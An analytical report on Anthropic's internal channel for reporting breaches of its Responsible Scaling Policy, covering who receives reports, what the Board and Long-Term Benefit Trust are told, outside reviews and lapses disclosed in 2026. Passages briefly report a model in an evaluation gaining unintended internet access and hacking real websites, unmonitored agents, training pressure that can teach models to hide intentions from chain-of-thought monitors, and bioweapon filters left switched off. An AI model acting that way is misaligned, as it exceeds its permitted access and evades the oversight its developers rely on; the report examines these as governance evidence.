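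This matters more now that staff can choose a recipient. The researcher in the example might want to avoid the RSO, who gave the unsatisfying answer, and write to another executive. With email, the researcher would have to give up anonymity to reach a more independent reader. In the RSP, Anthropic promises a choice of recipients for reports in general, including anonymous ones, so the hotline ought to offer it too. The hotline would also need to keep the report from the RSO until the chosen recipient had decided what to do with it.

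Another Anthropic project could make anonymity harder to preserve. Under the Roadmap, the company wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders". There are good reasons to do this, including the risk that an AI model or a spy sabotages the work. But the same records might identify the few people who opened an evaluation file in the days before somebody complained about it. There is no sign that Anthropic has used such records to identify someone who made a report. The company could reassure staff by forbidding this use, except when the person knew the report was false.

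### The blacked-out names

In the public copy of the February edition, Anthropic has blacked out the names of the people who can receive a report instead of the RSO. It may have done this to spare them unwanted attention, and employees presumably see the names in the internal copy. But outsiders cannot tell whether the list meets the RSP's requirements.

Section 4 of version 3.4 calls for an executive who does not report to the RSO and, for complaints about the RSO's conduct, a member of the Board. Daniela Amodei is a director and presumably does not report to the RSO, so she could fill both roles. Anthropic could therefore comply with section 4 without providing what readers asked for in 2024, a director other than the Amodeis.

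The new policy may well go further than that, since it names more than one alternative. If one of them is a director elected by the LTBT, an employee with a complaint about both the RSO and the chief executive now has someone to report it to. If they are all executives, the employee can choose who receives the report, but the RSP does not rule out that everyone on the list works for the person accused.

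Anthropic could settle the question without naming anyone by publishing the recipients' roles, such as "a director elected by the trust" or "an executive outside research", and saying which of them can open an investigation without the RSO's agreement. This would also help people outside the company. AIWI understood the December edition to let research partners and evaluation organisations use the channel. If that is still true, an evaluator who has only the public copy can see that alternatives to the RSO exist, but not who they are.

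## What the board and the trust are told, April to December 2026

The Board should hear about a report within about three months, no matter who opens it first, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) may never hear about it. The trustees receive a good deal of information about the dangers of Anthropic's models, and in April 2026 they gained new powers to question it, but that information comes through the company's risk assessments. The table shows what version 3.4 of the RSP guarantees each body.

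| Information or decision | Board | LTBT |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of possible noncompliance | Quarterly update | Nothing promised |
| Substantiated report involving a material safety risk | Prompt notice | Nothing promised |
| Approved Risk Report, executives' decisions and staff feedback | Receives promptly | Receives promptly |
| Briefings on training, evaluations, safeguards and risk | Nothing promised | Regular |
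| Risk Report that depends heavily on marginal risk | Must approve | Must approve |
| Choice of outside reviewers for a Risk Report | Consulted | Must approve |
| Changes to the RSP | Must approve | Consulted |
| Yearly outside review of procedure | Nothing promised | Nothing promised |

### What the Board hears about reports

Anthropic promises the Board quarterly updates on reports of potential noncompliance, "whether substantiated or not". This lets directors see complaints that an investigator rejected, including those about dangers that break no rule. If an employee reports that a release was reckless and the investigator finds that the RSP allowed it, the report is unsubstantiated even if the danger is real, and the quarterly update may be the only way the directors learn of the danger.

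The RSP does not specify how detailed an update must be. A list of cases with a one-line outcome for each would probably be enough, but for reports under SB 53, California law requires the company to share the reports themselves and its responses. The RSP also does not specify who writes the update. The Integrity and Compliance team would be the sensible choice, since it tracks every case. If the Responsible Scaling Officer writes it, that officer could be summarizing a complaint about themselves for the directors.

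Three months is also a long time between updates because Anthropic changed its rules so often in 2026. If an employee had reported a breach on 3 April and the next update had come at the end of June, the Board would have approved versions 3.2 and 3.3 before hearing of the report. Directors could have voted to relax a rule without knowing that an employee had reported a breach of it. There is no evidence that this happened, but Anthropic could easily prevent it by telling directors about any open report on a rule before they vote to change it.

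The Board gets faster notice only if the company determines that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. The RSP does not specify who makes either determination. Whoever investigates will presumably decide whether the report is substantiated, but that will often depend on what a rule means, which the RSO decides. Deciding whether there is a material safety risk requires a judgment about risk, and the chief executive and the RSO have the final say on the company's risk assessments. An executive whose decision is the subject of the complaint may therefore influence both determinations.

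"Promptly" applies only after both determinations are made, so a slow investigation delays the notice. Some serious breaches might never qualify for prompt notice. For example, if the company stopped briefing the trustees, that would be a clear and worrying breach of the RSP, but an executive could argue that it created no safety risk by itself and leave it for the quarterly update.

Another gap in the current wording is that section 4 does not require the chief executive and the RSO to tell the Board about a serious breach if they discover it themselves and nobody reports it. Under version 2.0, the RSO had to tell the Board promptly about any noncompliance that posed material risk, however the company had discovered it. The executives might well tell the Board anyway, and a breach that affected safeguards should appear in the next Risk Report. But an employee who assumes the Board already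 knows would do better to file a report, because that creates the duty to inform it.

The RSP does not require Anthropic to tell the public about a substantiated breach, and it gives no test for when the company should. There are good reasons for discretion, since announcing a gap in the filters before fixing it would help people exploit it. These reasons mostly justify delaying notice, but the RSP would allow the company never to give it.

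### Why the trustees may not hear

Neither the RSP nor the public copy of the reporting policy names the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) as a recipient of reports, updates or notices. Nothing suggests that any of the blacked-out names is a trustee's, though one conceivably could be.

The trustees could learn of a report from a director they elected. The RSP neither requires nor forbids this, and directors usually have to keep the Board's business confidential. Outside the RSP, the company's certificate of incorporation entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain Board actions that may materially affect the business, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else is one such action, according to loops. An employee's complaint is unlikely to trigger this right unless the Board proposes drastic action in response.

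The trustees can remove the directors they elected, and a director who ignores a serious complaint is a good candidate for removal. But the trustees can use that power sensibly only if they know about the complaint. The case for leaving them out is that they cannot order an investigation, and that each additional reader makes it more likely that someone will recognise an anonymous reporter. A short notice of each substantiated breach, without details that could identify the reporter, would be enough and would carry little risk. The trustees were entitled to reports on deficiencies in 2023, under version 1.0 of the policy.

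### Risk Reports and staff feedback

The Board and the LTBT receive much more about risk. Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report, and the company then asks staff for "comprehensive internal feedback" on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the RSO, who approve the report and decide what to do about the models it covers. They must then promptly send their decisions, the report and the feedback to both bodies.

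This gives employees a route to the trustees that the reporting channel lacks. For example, a security engineer might notice that a draft describes a monitoring system that has been broken for a month. A noncompliance report about this would reach the Board but might not reach the trustees, while feedback on the draft should reach both. Even if the drafters correct the draft in response, the comment should still go to the trustees and show them that there was a problem.

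Feedback is also a poor substitute for a report because it probably carries the engineer's name and the company has no duty to investigate it. The RSP's promise against retaliation may not cover someone who only comments on a draft. The RSP also does not specify whether the executives must forward all comments in full or may summarize them. The engineer's best option is probably to give feedback and file a report, though a report filed the same week would not stay anonymous for long.

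The trustees usually receive the feedback only after the executives have decided. The exception is a decision that depends heavily on marginal risk, the comparison with other developers. The Board and the LTBT must then both approve the Risk Report. This is the only point in the RSP where the trustees can directly withhold approval from a decision to go ahead.

Whether the exception applies depends on how the executives justify the decision. If they judge that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk and rely even partly on marginal risk, the report must compare Anthropic with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected the assessment, discuss the benefits of continuing and describe what the company has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. They need approval only if marginal risk plays a "major role". The executives could therefore discuss competitors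 at length in the report and still go ahead without that approval. Trustees who receive such a report should ask what the executives would have decided without the comparison.

GovAI thinks Risk Reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting. What the trustees see also relies largely on self-reporting, because company employees write the reports and two executives approve them. The staff feedback is valuable because it is the only part of the package those executives did not write or approve.

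### What the trust gained in April

Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April, gave the LTBT the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. It also made regular briefings a formal requirement. The briefings cover model training, capability evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses. The RSP does not set how often they must happen, and it does not list reports of noncompliance among the topics. A trustee is free to ask at a briefing whether there have been any such reports, and an executive would find it awkward to refuse to answer.

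The power to request a review is the more important gain. Without a request, Anthropic must get an outside review only when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model beyond the research-acceleration threshold. The LTBT can request one at any time, for a whole report or some of its sections. Anthropic determined in November that the threshold had been met, but it was looking ahead to future models, so it could argue that no current model triggers the rule. The trustees can avoid that argument by requesting a review.

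Reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They get the report within a week of the Board and the LTBT receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. They assess whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with it and what would reduce the risk. They must also be free to criticise how Anthropic behaved during the review. A review that the trustees request may be private, but the RSP does not specify who decides whether it is.

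If the trustees heard that staff had never run an evaluation described in a report, they could ask for this kind of review of that section. The reviewer might notice that the results looked thin or inconsistent. But the reviewer could miss a well-written false account, because they would have only the report and the company's answers to follow-up questions, with no right to inspect the underlying records or interview staff.

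Reviewers must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income or reputation. Their organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people who do the work cannot be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at the company. The RSP sets no such standard for the people who receive reports of noncompliance. Daniela Amodei, who was the designated recipient for complaints about the RSO in December 2025, would fail several of the requirements for reviewers.

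### Fewer readers from July

Version 3.4 guarantees access to the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, rather than all staff with regular clearance. The change affects final reports, which staff receive after the feedback round. An employee who finds an error then has to raise it some other way, and it will not automatically reach the trustees. Two hundred readers are still plenty to catch excessive redactions in the public version, if some of them are willing to object. The RSP does not specify who chooses them or how, and a group of mostly managers and the report's drafters would be much less useful than one that included sceptical researchers from other teams.

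Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public version, as it had already done in its previous report, and Anthropic aims to give a brief reason for each. This helps the trustees a little, because they can compare the public version with their own copy and ask about any omission that seems hard to justify. The LTBT, the Board, the chief executive and the RSO can each declare a report "significantly redacted", and the executives cannot overrule the trustees on that point.

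### The yearly review of procedure

In October 2024, Anthropic first promised yearly third-party reviews of its compliance, so it should have commissioned about two by December 2026. It is unclear whether the company has published either. The RSP does not require it to publish the reviews, or even to show them to the Board or the LTBT.

A reviewer could check the reporting channel by confirming that the Board received four updates in a year, that staff could choose between at least two recipients for a report, and that the company documented its findings on each one. Since the review covers only procedure, the reviewer would not normally ask whether an investigator was right to reject a complaint.

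The procedural review is probably the best available check on the reporting channel, since most of the channel's likely failures are procedural. The records would show, for example, if nobody had opened a report for two months. It is therefore strange that the rules for choosing the reviewer are so loose. The LTBT must approve those who review Risk Reports, but Anthropic can choose the procedural reviewer without its approval, and the rules on conflicts of interest do not explicitly apply. The company also promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out the RSP, which serve the same purpose but are less independent.

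### The directors and trustees

In early October 2026, the Board had three directors in seats that the LTBT fills: Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi were also on the Board. Anthropic announced Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as the trust's appointee. His arrival gave the trust's directors a majority, but they lost it in May when Jay Kreps resigned; loops presumes that Kreps had a conflict of interest. Because no other seat was left for Liddell, loops inferred that the trust had appointed him.

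In its October registration statement, Anthropic wrote that the trust's directors would make up a majority of the Board's "authorized members", a count that includes empty seats. While one of the trust's four seats is empty, the other directors can tie with the trust's three. Under the certificate in force in early October, the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei should have no casting vote on a complaint about himself. It is less clear whether he would lose that vote on a complaint about the RSO, with whom he approves every Risk Report.

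The registration statement also names Daniela Amodei as chair of the Board. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article about the filing published by KSL, reports that Hastings is the lead independent director, that Narasimhan and Liddell make up a safety and risk committee, and that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominations and governance committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee, which would exclude her because she is an executive. But it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic is one because the LTBT controls most of the Board. The trust is supposed to make the Board more independent, but this power allows an executive to sit on the committee.

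The LTBT had four trustees and a vacancy in late October. Kahn lists Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive who chairs it; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security research centre; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July; and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them built his reputation in AI safety, so in their work under the RSP they may find it hard to tell which staff criticisms of an evaluation are important. The power to bring in expert reviewers should help.

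### How independent the recipients are

Anthropic publicly answers doubts about its independence mainly by pointing to the trust. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) described the LTBT as a check on how it develops and deploys AI, and said the trustees were independent of its management and investors and held no equity. This is a strength because a trustee does not lose money when a safety problem delays a product, whereas most people at the company could.

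Trustees who might later want to work for Anthropic's executives also have a reason not to annoy them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. A rule against trustees joining the company for a few years after leaving the trust would remove this source of pressure. Anthropic also says that the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company has at least some say in who oversees it.

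The trustees do not receive the reports, which is the larger problem with Anthropic's answer. Their independence helps an employee with a complaint only through the directors they elect. Those directors do not work for the Amodeis, and they get the quarterly updates. So a complaint about an executive should eventually reach several people with no obvious personal reason to suppress it, which is better than many companies could offer.

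The executives get the updates too. The RSP has no rule that keeps directors from reading about complaints against themselves, so Dario Amodei could learn from the Board's papers that someone had accused him of a breach. If the update included enough detail for the independent directors to judge the complaint, he might also be able to guess who wrote it.

A complaint about the RSO raises a different problem, because the director who receives it can still be Daniela Amodei. She and the RSO (Jared Kaplan, if he still holds the post) are both co-founders, and the co-founders together cast most of the votes for the directors whom the trust does not elect. Kaplan would therefore help decide whether the person investigating him kept her seat. This may not change much in practice, since the two have worked together for many years, but it could reasonably make an employee less willing to trust the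 channel.

When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who could say no when safety and commercial interests conflict. He recalled that OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors pressed for his return, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

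Anthropic's investors have less power over its Board, but its employees may have more. The employees are due to receive a special class of shares with votes on a few matters, and on Mowshowitz's reading they could help the founders overrule the trust. If the trust's directors acted against a popular founder because of an anonymous complaint, they might therefore need to persuade the staff that the complaint was true, which would be hard without revealing who made it.

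Without changing who sits on the Board, Anthropic could send any report about an executive to Hastings or to the safety and risk committee, and leave the accused person out of the update until the investigation ends. Both steps are compatible with version 3.4, and the company may already do something similar under the blacked-out parts of its reporting policy. If so, publishing that rule would reassure staff without naming anyone who has made a report.

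## What known breaches and outside reviews show about the channel in use

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone at Anthropic has used the channel to report a breach. The best direct evidence is an answer the company gave METR in 2025, which concerns only one kind of risk. Other evidence comes from lapses that came to light in 2026 and from people who have worked at Anthropic. It matters who found each lapse and how, because it is a bad sign for the channel if staff could see a problem for months and nobody reported it. A problem that nobody noticed is little evidence either way.

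### METR's question in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic gave METR a draft report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The draft argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, after METR asked the company for more detail on five points. Four were technical, such as the accuracy of Anthropic's monitoring systems. The fifth was whether any employees had blown the whistle over the report or the documents it relied on, such as the system card (the published safety assessment) for Opus 4.

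Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies did apply to the report. It also said that nobody had reported a breach of the RSP "related to sabotage risks or mitigations".

That is a narrower statement than METR had asked for. Anthropic could truthfully have given the same answer even if an employee had complained that the system card misdescribed a test for biological weapons, or if someone had objected to the sabotage analysis without alleging a breach of the RSP.

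There was also little to breach. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for potential future obligations under the RSP, which until then had mainly come into force to deal with misuse by people. An employee who found the analysis too optimistic would usually have disagreed with its authors without having a breach to report. Zero reports is therefore about what one would expect, whether or not staff trusted the channel.

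METR had little means of checking the answer, but it could test some of the company's other statements. Anthropic had filled in an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on, for example that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. METR asked the company to let employees read its answers, and got permission to interview people who had not yet seen them. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on Slack, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had managed to interview one employee, whose beliefs did not differ substantially from what the company had written.

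The checklist had no question about whistleblowing, so the interview tested other answers. More interviews might not have helped much, because employees would not normally know whether a colleague had filed an anonymous report. METR would have needed the case records, or at least a count of reports from the company that runs the hotline.

In one technical answer on the checklist, Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer was probably an honest mistake. On whistleblowing, METR gives only the company's answer and describes no similar recheck.

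METR also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, because a company's claim to have found nothing concerning is more convincing if the company has looked hard. METR was discussing model behaviour, but its advice also applies to a claim that no one has reported a breach.

### The Mythos dates

The dispute in the spring of 2026 was over whether Anthropic had published a required analysis late. Version 3.0 of the RSP required Anthropic to publicly discuss a new model's risks if it publicly deployed the model and judged it significantly more capable than any in its latest Risk Report. The 30-day duty required the same for riskier models in internal use.

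Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, the day version 3.0 took effect. It published its discussion of the model's risks on 7 April, when it announced the model and Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access for defensive security work. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that this was probably too late under the first duty and possibly under the second.

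The argument about public deployment relies on what Anthropic wrote on 7 April. It named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and said many of them had already been using the model for "several weeks". It had also given more than 40 other organisations access. In the system card, Anthropic quoted the duty on releasing a more capable model and judged Mythos significantly more capable than its predecessor, so it seems to have treated the April release as a public deployment. But that release was also limited, and if access for 40 organisations counted, it is hard to see why earlier access for some of the world's largest technology companies did not.

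One commenter thought the natural meaning of "public deployment" was that a member of the general public could use the model. On that reading, neither release counted as a public deployment, and Anthropic published a discussion that the RSP did not yet require. The commenter suggested that someone might have copied the passage in the system card from an earlier one, or drafted it when the company still planned a general release. The post's author replied that the RSP would then not cover a model that outside companies can use but the public cannot. Another commenter objected to this kind of defence, arguing that a company that does not want to be held to the stronger reading of a promise should stop making ambiguous ones.

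The 30-day argument is weaker. If Anthropic had determined on the first day that Mythos posed significant risks beyond those of its public models, the discussion would have been due around 25 March. Any determination up to 8 March would have put the deadline before 7 April. Anthropic did conclude that the risk from misalignment was "very low, but higher than for previous models", but it is unclear whether a small increase in a very low risk is "significant". The author called the question iffy. The author had also consulted Claude Opus 4.6, which responded that there was a strong case that Anthropic had broken the rule.

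It seems more likely than not that Anthropic applied its own term inconsistently, but less clear that it broke the RSP. The post's author did not think the delay itself mattered much, but saw it as a sign of whether the company could follow a checklist, which it would also need to do when the stakes were higher. No reply from Anthropic appears in the discussion under the post.

Outsiders raised the problem, using documents that Anthropic had just published. The author and some others noticed the possible 30-day breach, and Claude Opus pointed out the partner release while the author was writing the post. By then, they could only criticise. In March, only the partners and Anthropic's staff could have compared the partners' access with the RSP. An employee who filed a report that month might have got the discussion published several weeks earlier.

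The post and its comments don't show whether anyone did. Somebody may have asked the RSO informally, heard that a limited release was not a public deployment, and not pursued it further.

The post recommended that Anthropic define public deployment as any deployment outside the company and decide, before staff start using a model, whether it needs a public discussion. The August Risk Report has a section on the review before internal deployment, which might be a natural place for that decision.

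### Eleven months without filters

The contractor lapse is more serious than the Mythos dates, and its facts are much less disputable. Constantin (2026) describes it in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, using the Risk Report that Anthropic published on 14 August.

Anthropic pays people, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and judge their answers. In May 2025 it released its first model with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

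A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so when a classifier would have raised a concern, no record reached the people responsible for reviewing it. The vendors vetted the contractors, and many had no screening that could have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. The company wrote in a footnote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

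After finding the gap, Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check everything people had typed during the affected period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of these. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. These numbers are reassuring given 133 million exchanges, but they depend on how well Sonnet 5 could recognise a dangerous question.

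An employee who knew the facts in 2025 would have had a good case that the company was not complying with the policy. The ASL-3 protections include controls on who may bypass the filters, and a misplaced setting let about 50,000 people bypass them. But it seems nobody at the company connected the facts for eleven months. In *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Darth Sahara (2026) writes that Anthropic discovered the problem only in April 2026.

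The date alone does not show who noticed the gap, or whether that person used the hotline, posted on Slack or was fixing something else. Probably nobody had successfully reported the gap before then. If someone had tried, the report did not reach anyone who understood it.

Some people could have noticed the problem. Whoever applied the setting could have known what it did. The employees behind the 757 flagged transcripts were presumably getting answers that a customer would not have got, but people testing a model inside the company expect the filters to be off, and they would have had no reason to think that contractors were working under the same conditions. The missing logs made the problem harder to see, because the usual dashboards would have shown no alarming traffic from the platforms whether or not there was any.

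The contractors had the most direct experience. A few of them probably asked about dangerous biology and got an answer where a customer would have been blocked. Anthropic's policy is supposed to protect contractors, but someone working for a vendor may never have heard of the RSP, let alone a hotline for reporting breaches. Anthropic could link to the hotline on the platforms contractors use every day.

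Anthropic also gave its February 2026 verdict on catastrophic risk while the filters were off. Any staff comments on that assessment did not lead the company to the gap. Feedback on a draft mostly tests its reasoning, and a reader who sees a sentence about classifiers won't think to check whether they are running everywhere without first wondering if they are.

### Lapses that other reviews turned up

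Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses other admissions in the August document. Among them are that the company put grading pressure on models' chain of thought, a subject on which it had corrected itself to METR a year earlier, and that in one instance unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored. He was grateful for these disclosures, many of which he thought the company did not have to make, and his opinion of Anthropic improved moderately, on the presumption that it was not leaving out the worst. That seems reasonable, since a company bent on hiding its failures would be unlikely to publish the figures on contractors.

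He was less impressed by its ability to notice problems. In one evaluation, he writes, an AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which it hacked real websites. Anthropic did not notice until it carried out a large retrospective review, which he attributes to events at OpenAI, not to an employee's report.

The RSP channel would probably not have been the right place for such a report, because cyberattacks now fall under the separate compliance framework. According to a list by Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic afterwards wrote to Congress that the hacking was "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence that the model had the wrong goals, and later walked the letter back. Dario Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. An employee who thought the letter misleading before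 it went out would have had a legitimate complaint, but probably not one about the RSP either.

According to Mowshowitz, the LTBT had not used its new power to request an outside review of a report by the time the August report came out. He would have used it for the next report at the latest. The contractor lapse strengthens his case, because an outside reviewer could ask how the company found the gap, who had known about the setting, and whether any of them had tried to tell someone.

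### How much METR could see in 2026

METR reviewed parts of the August report, at first with less access to staff than it had had a year before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their October review "relatively lightweight" and explain that they based it solely on the internal version of the report. They therefore had no interviews to draw on, and would have learned of disagreements among employees only if the report described them. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it and did neither, but it is easier for a company to leave a review alone when the reviewers have seen only what the company wrote.

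Those terms were already out of date, because four days earlier Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, had reported that METR researchers would be able to use the company's internal systems much as its employees do. Such access could help an outsider learn much more about the channel. A METR researcher who sees how people discuss a missed deadline on internal systems can judge whether open discussion takes the place of formal reports. The researcher might also be the first to notice a breach, and could then learn firsthand how the company treats someone who reports one.

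METR had high access when it wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing secrets that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it could share its broadest conclusions about risk.

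By the company's own reasoning, Anthropic should not redact the number of reports staff file in a year, because it would not help a competitor train a better model. METR could ask for that number next time. It could also repeat its 2025 question without letting Anthropic limit the answer to sabotage, and ask the Integrity and Compliance team to show it the case log with names removed.

### Resignations and staff accounts

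The best-known complaint by an Anthropic employee in 2026 did not come to light through the channel. On 7 September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, put the audience for the post at 159 million views within days. (Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, as he discloses.)

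Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported that Coxon was worried that Anthropic and its competitors were not acting responsibly. Under the RSP, this is a disagreement about whether to build the technology and how fast, which an investigator could not have confirmed by checking a log or a date. The headline of an Axios story, *Scoop*, calls him a whistleblower, which is fair in the loose sense that he warned the public about his employer. The term does not show that he knew of a breach or that the channel had failed him. He may have raised his worries internally first, but the reported reasons for his departure do not depend on whether he did.

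Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, and that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He lost the shares because of when he left, whereas OpenAI had threatened to take back shares that people had already earned. Most of his former colleagues still have something to lose. An employee with valuable shares has a reason to hope that a problem is minor, and anonymous reporting does not remove that reason.

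The public share sale in November probably made this worse. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company divided between people from effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, and people who have pinned their hopes on the share sale. Nolan also writes that the company is losing allies in the safety movement it grew out of. If the effective altruism group shrinks, fewer people may read the RSP closely enough to notice a breach.

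Other accounts suggest that Anthropic staff speak freely. In *'Argue with Dario'*, the company's head of growth says its culture encourages employees to challenge the chief executive openly on Slack. Hatfield-Dodds similarly said in 2024 that he would post a concern on Slack before using the hotline. Both men were defending their employer, though, and arguing with Dario Amodei about strategy is much more comfortable than accusing a named colleague of skipping an evaluation. The habit of open argument could even discourage staff from using the hotline, if an anonymous report came to look like an admission that they were afraid to raise the concern publicly.

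Former employees are freer to be critical, but their accounts also have gaps. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls working in a junior role at the company from October 2022 to May 2023, before the first RSP. He says he chose emotionally intense moments partly because sharing them does not go against the spirit of his confidentiality agreements, and he hopes former colleagues will fill in the rest. Someone with his scruples would leave out things like a missed evaluation or a disabled filter, so a lack of memoirs about breaches is weak evidence that there were none.

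### How to read a small number of reports

Suppose Anthropic announced that staff had filed one report in the past year. It would be tempting to conclude that the company had kept its rules well. But the number of reports depends on how many breaches there are, how many of them somebody notices, and how often a person who notices one files a report. A company with 4 breaches, where staff notice half and report half of those, can expect one report. So can a company with 40 breaches where staff notice half and report one in twenty. (These numbers are invented.)

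Chance makes the count even harder to interpret. If a company averages one report a year and reports are independent, it will get none in about 37% of years, so a fall from two reports to zero would mean very little.

A low number of reports has at least four possible explanations. The company may rarely break its rules. Staff may settle most problems in the open. They may distrust the channel or fear for their careers. They may also fail to notice breaches, as the contractor lapse suggests. More protection for people who report would help if distrust or fear is keeping staff quiet. If staff are missing breaches, the company instead needs better monitoring and staff who know what the RSP requires.

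The table shows what other figures one would expect to see under each explanation.

| Figure | Few breaches | Open discussion | Distrust | Nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses that audits or outsiders find | Few | Some, mostly known already | Some or many | Some or many |
| Did staff know of those lapses beforehand? | Too few to tell | Yes, and told colleagues | Yes, and kept quiet | No |
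| Concerns raised on Slack or by informal outreach | Few | Many | Few | Few |
| Share of formal reports that are anonymous | Low | Low | High | No clear pattern |
| Staff who say in an anonymous survey that they would report an executive | Most | Most | Few | Most |

The share of reports made anonymously is easy to publish, but with three reports a year it will vary by chance. A survey avoids that problem because it includes people who have never had anything to report. It should ask staff whether they would report a breach, whether they know how, and whom they would choose to receive the report. People tend to overestimate their own courage, so a low share saying they would report should be more worrying than a high share is reassuring.

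Counts of retaliation complaints are about as hard to interpret as counts of reports, because many people would rather leave than give up their anonymity to complain. A more useful measure would be how many of the people who reported under their own names were still at the company a year later, and how their promotions compared with those of similar colleagues. Because so few people would be involved, these figures should probably go to the Board or an outside reviewer rather than be published.

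The most informative figure would come from lapses that the company found other than through the hotline. For each one, an investigator could ask who had known about it, when, and whom they had told. If five engineers knew about a problem and all posted about it on Slack, they had a good reason not to use the hotline. If they knew and told nobody, the company should be alarmed. If nobody knew about the problem, nobody could have reported it.

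Anthropic already has several cases to start with. The four lapses it disclosed in October 2024 and the contractor filters show that any shortage of reports can't be explained only by breaches being rare. For the filters, the most likely explanation is that nobody understood what the setting had done. Mythos would be a better test of trust, because many employees must have known in March that outside companies had the model, and some of them must have known the RSP. They may all have believed that the company was following it, which Anthropic could check by asking them.
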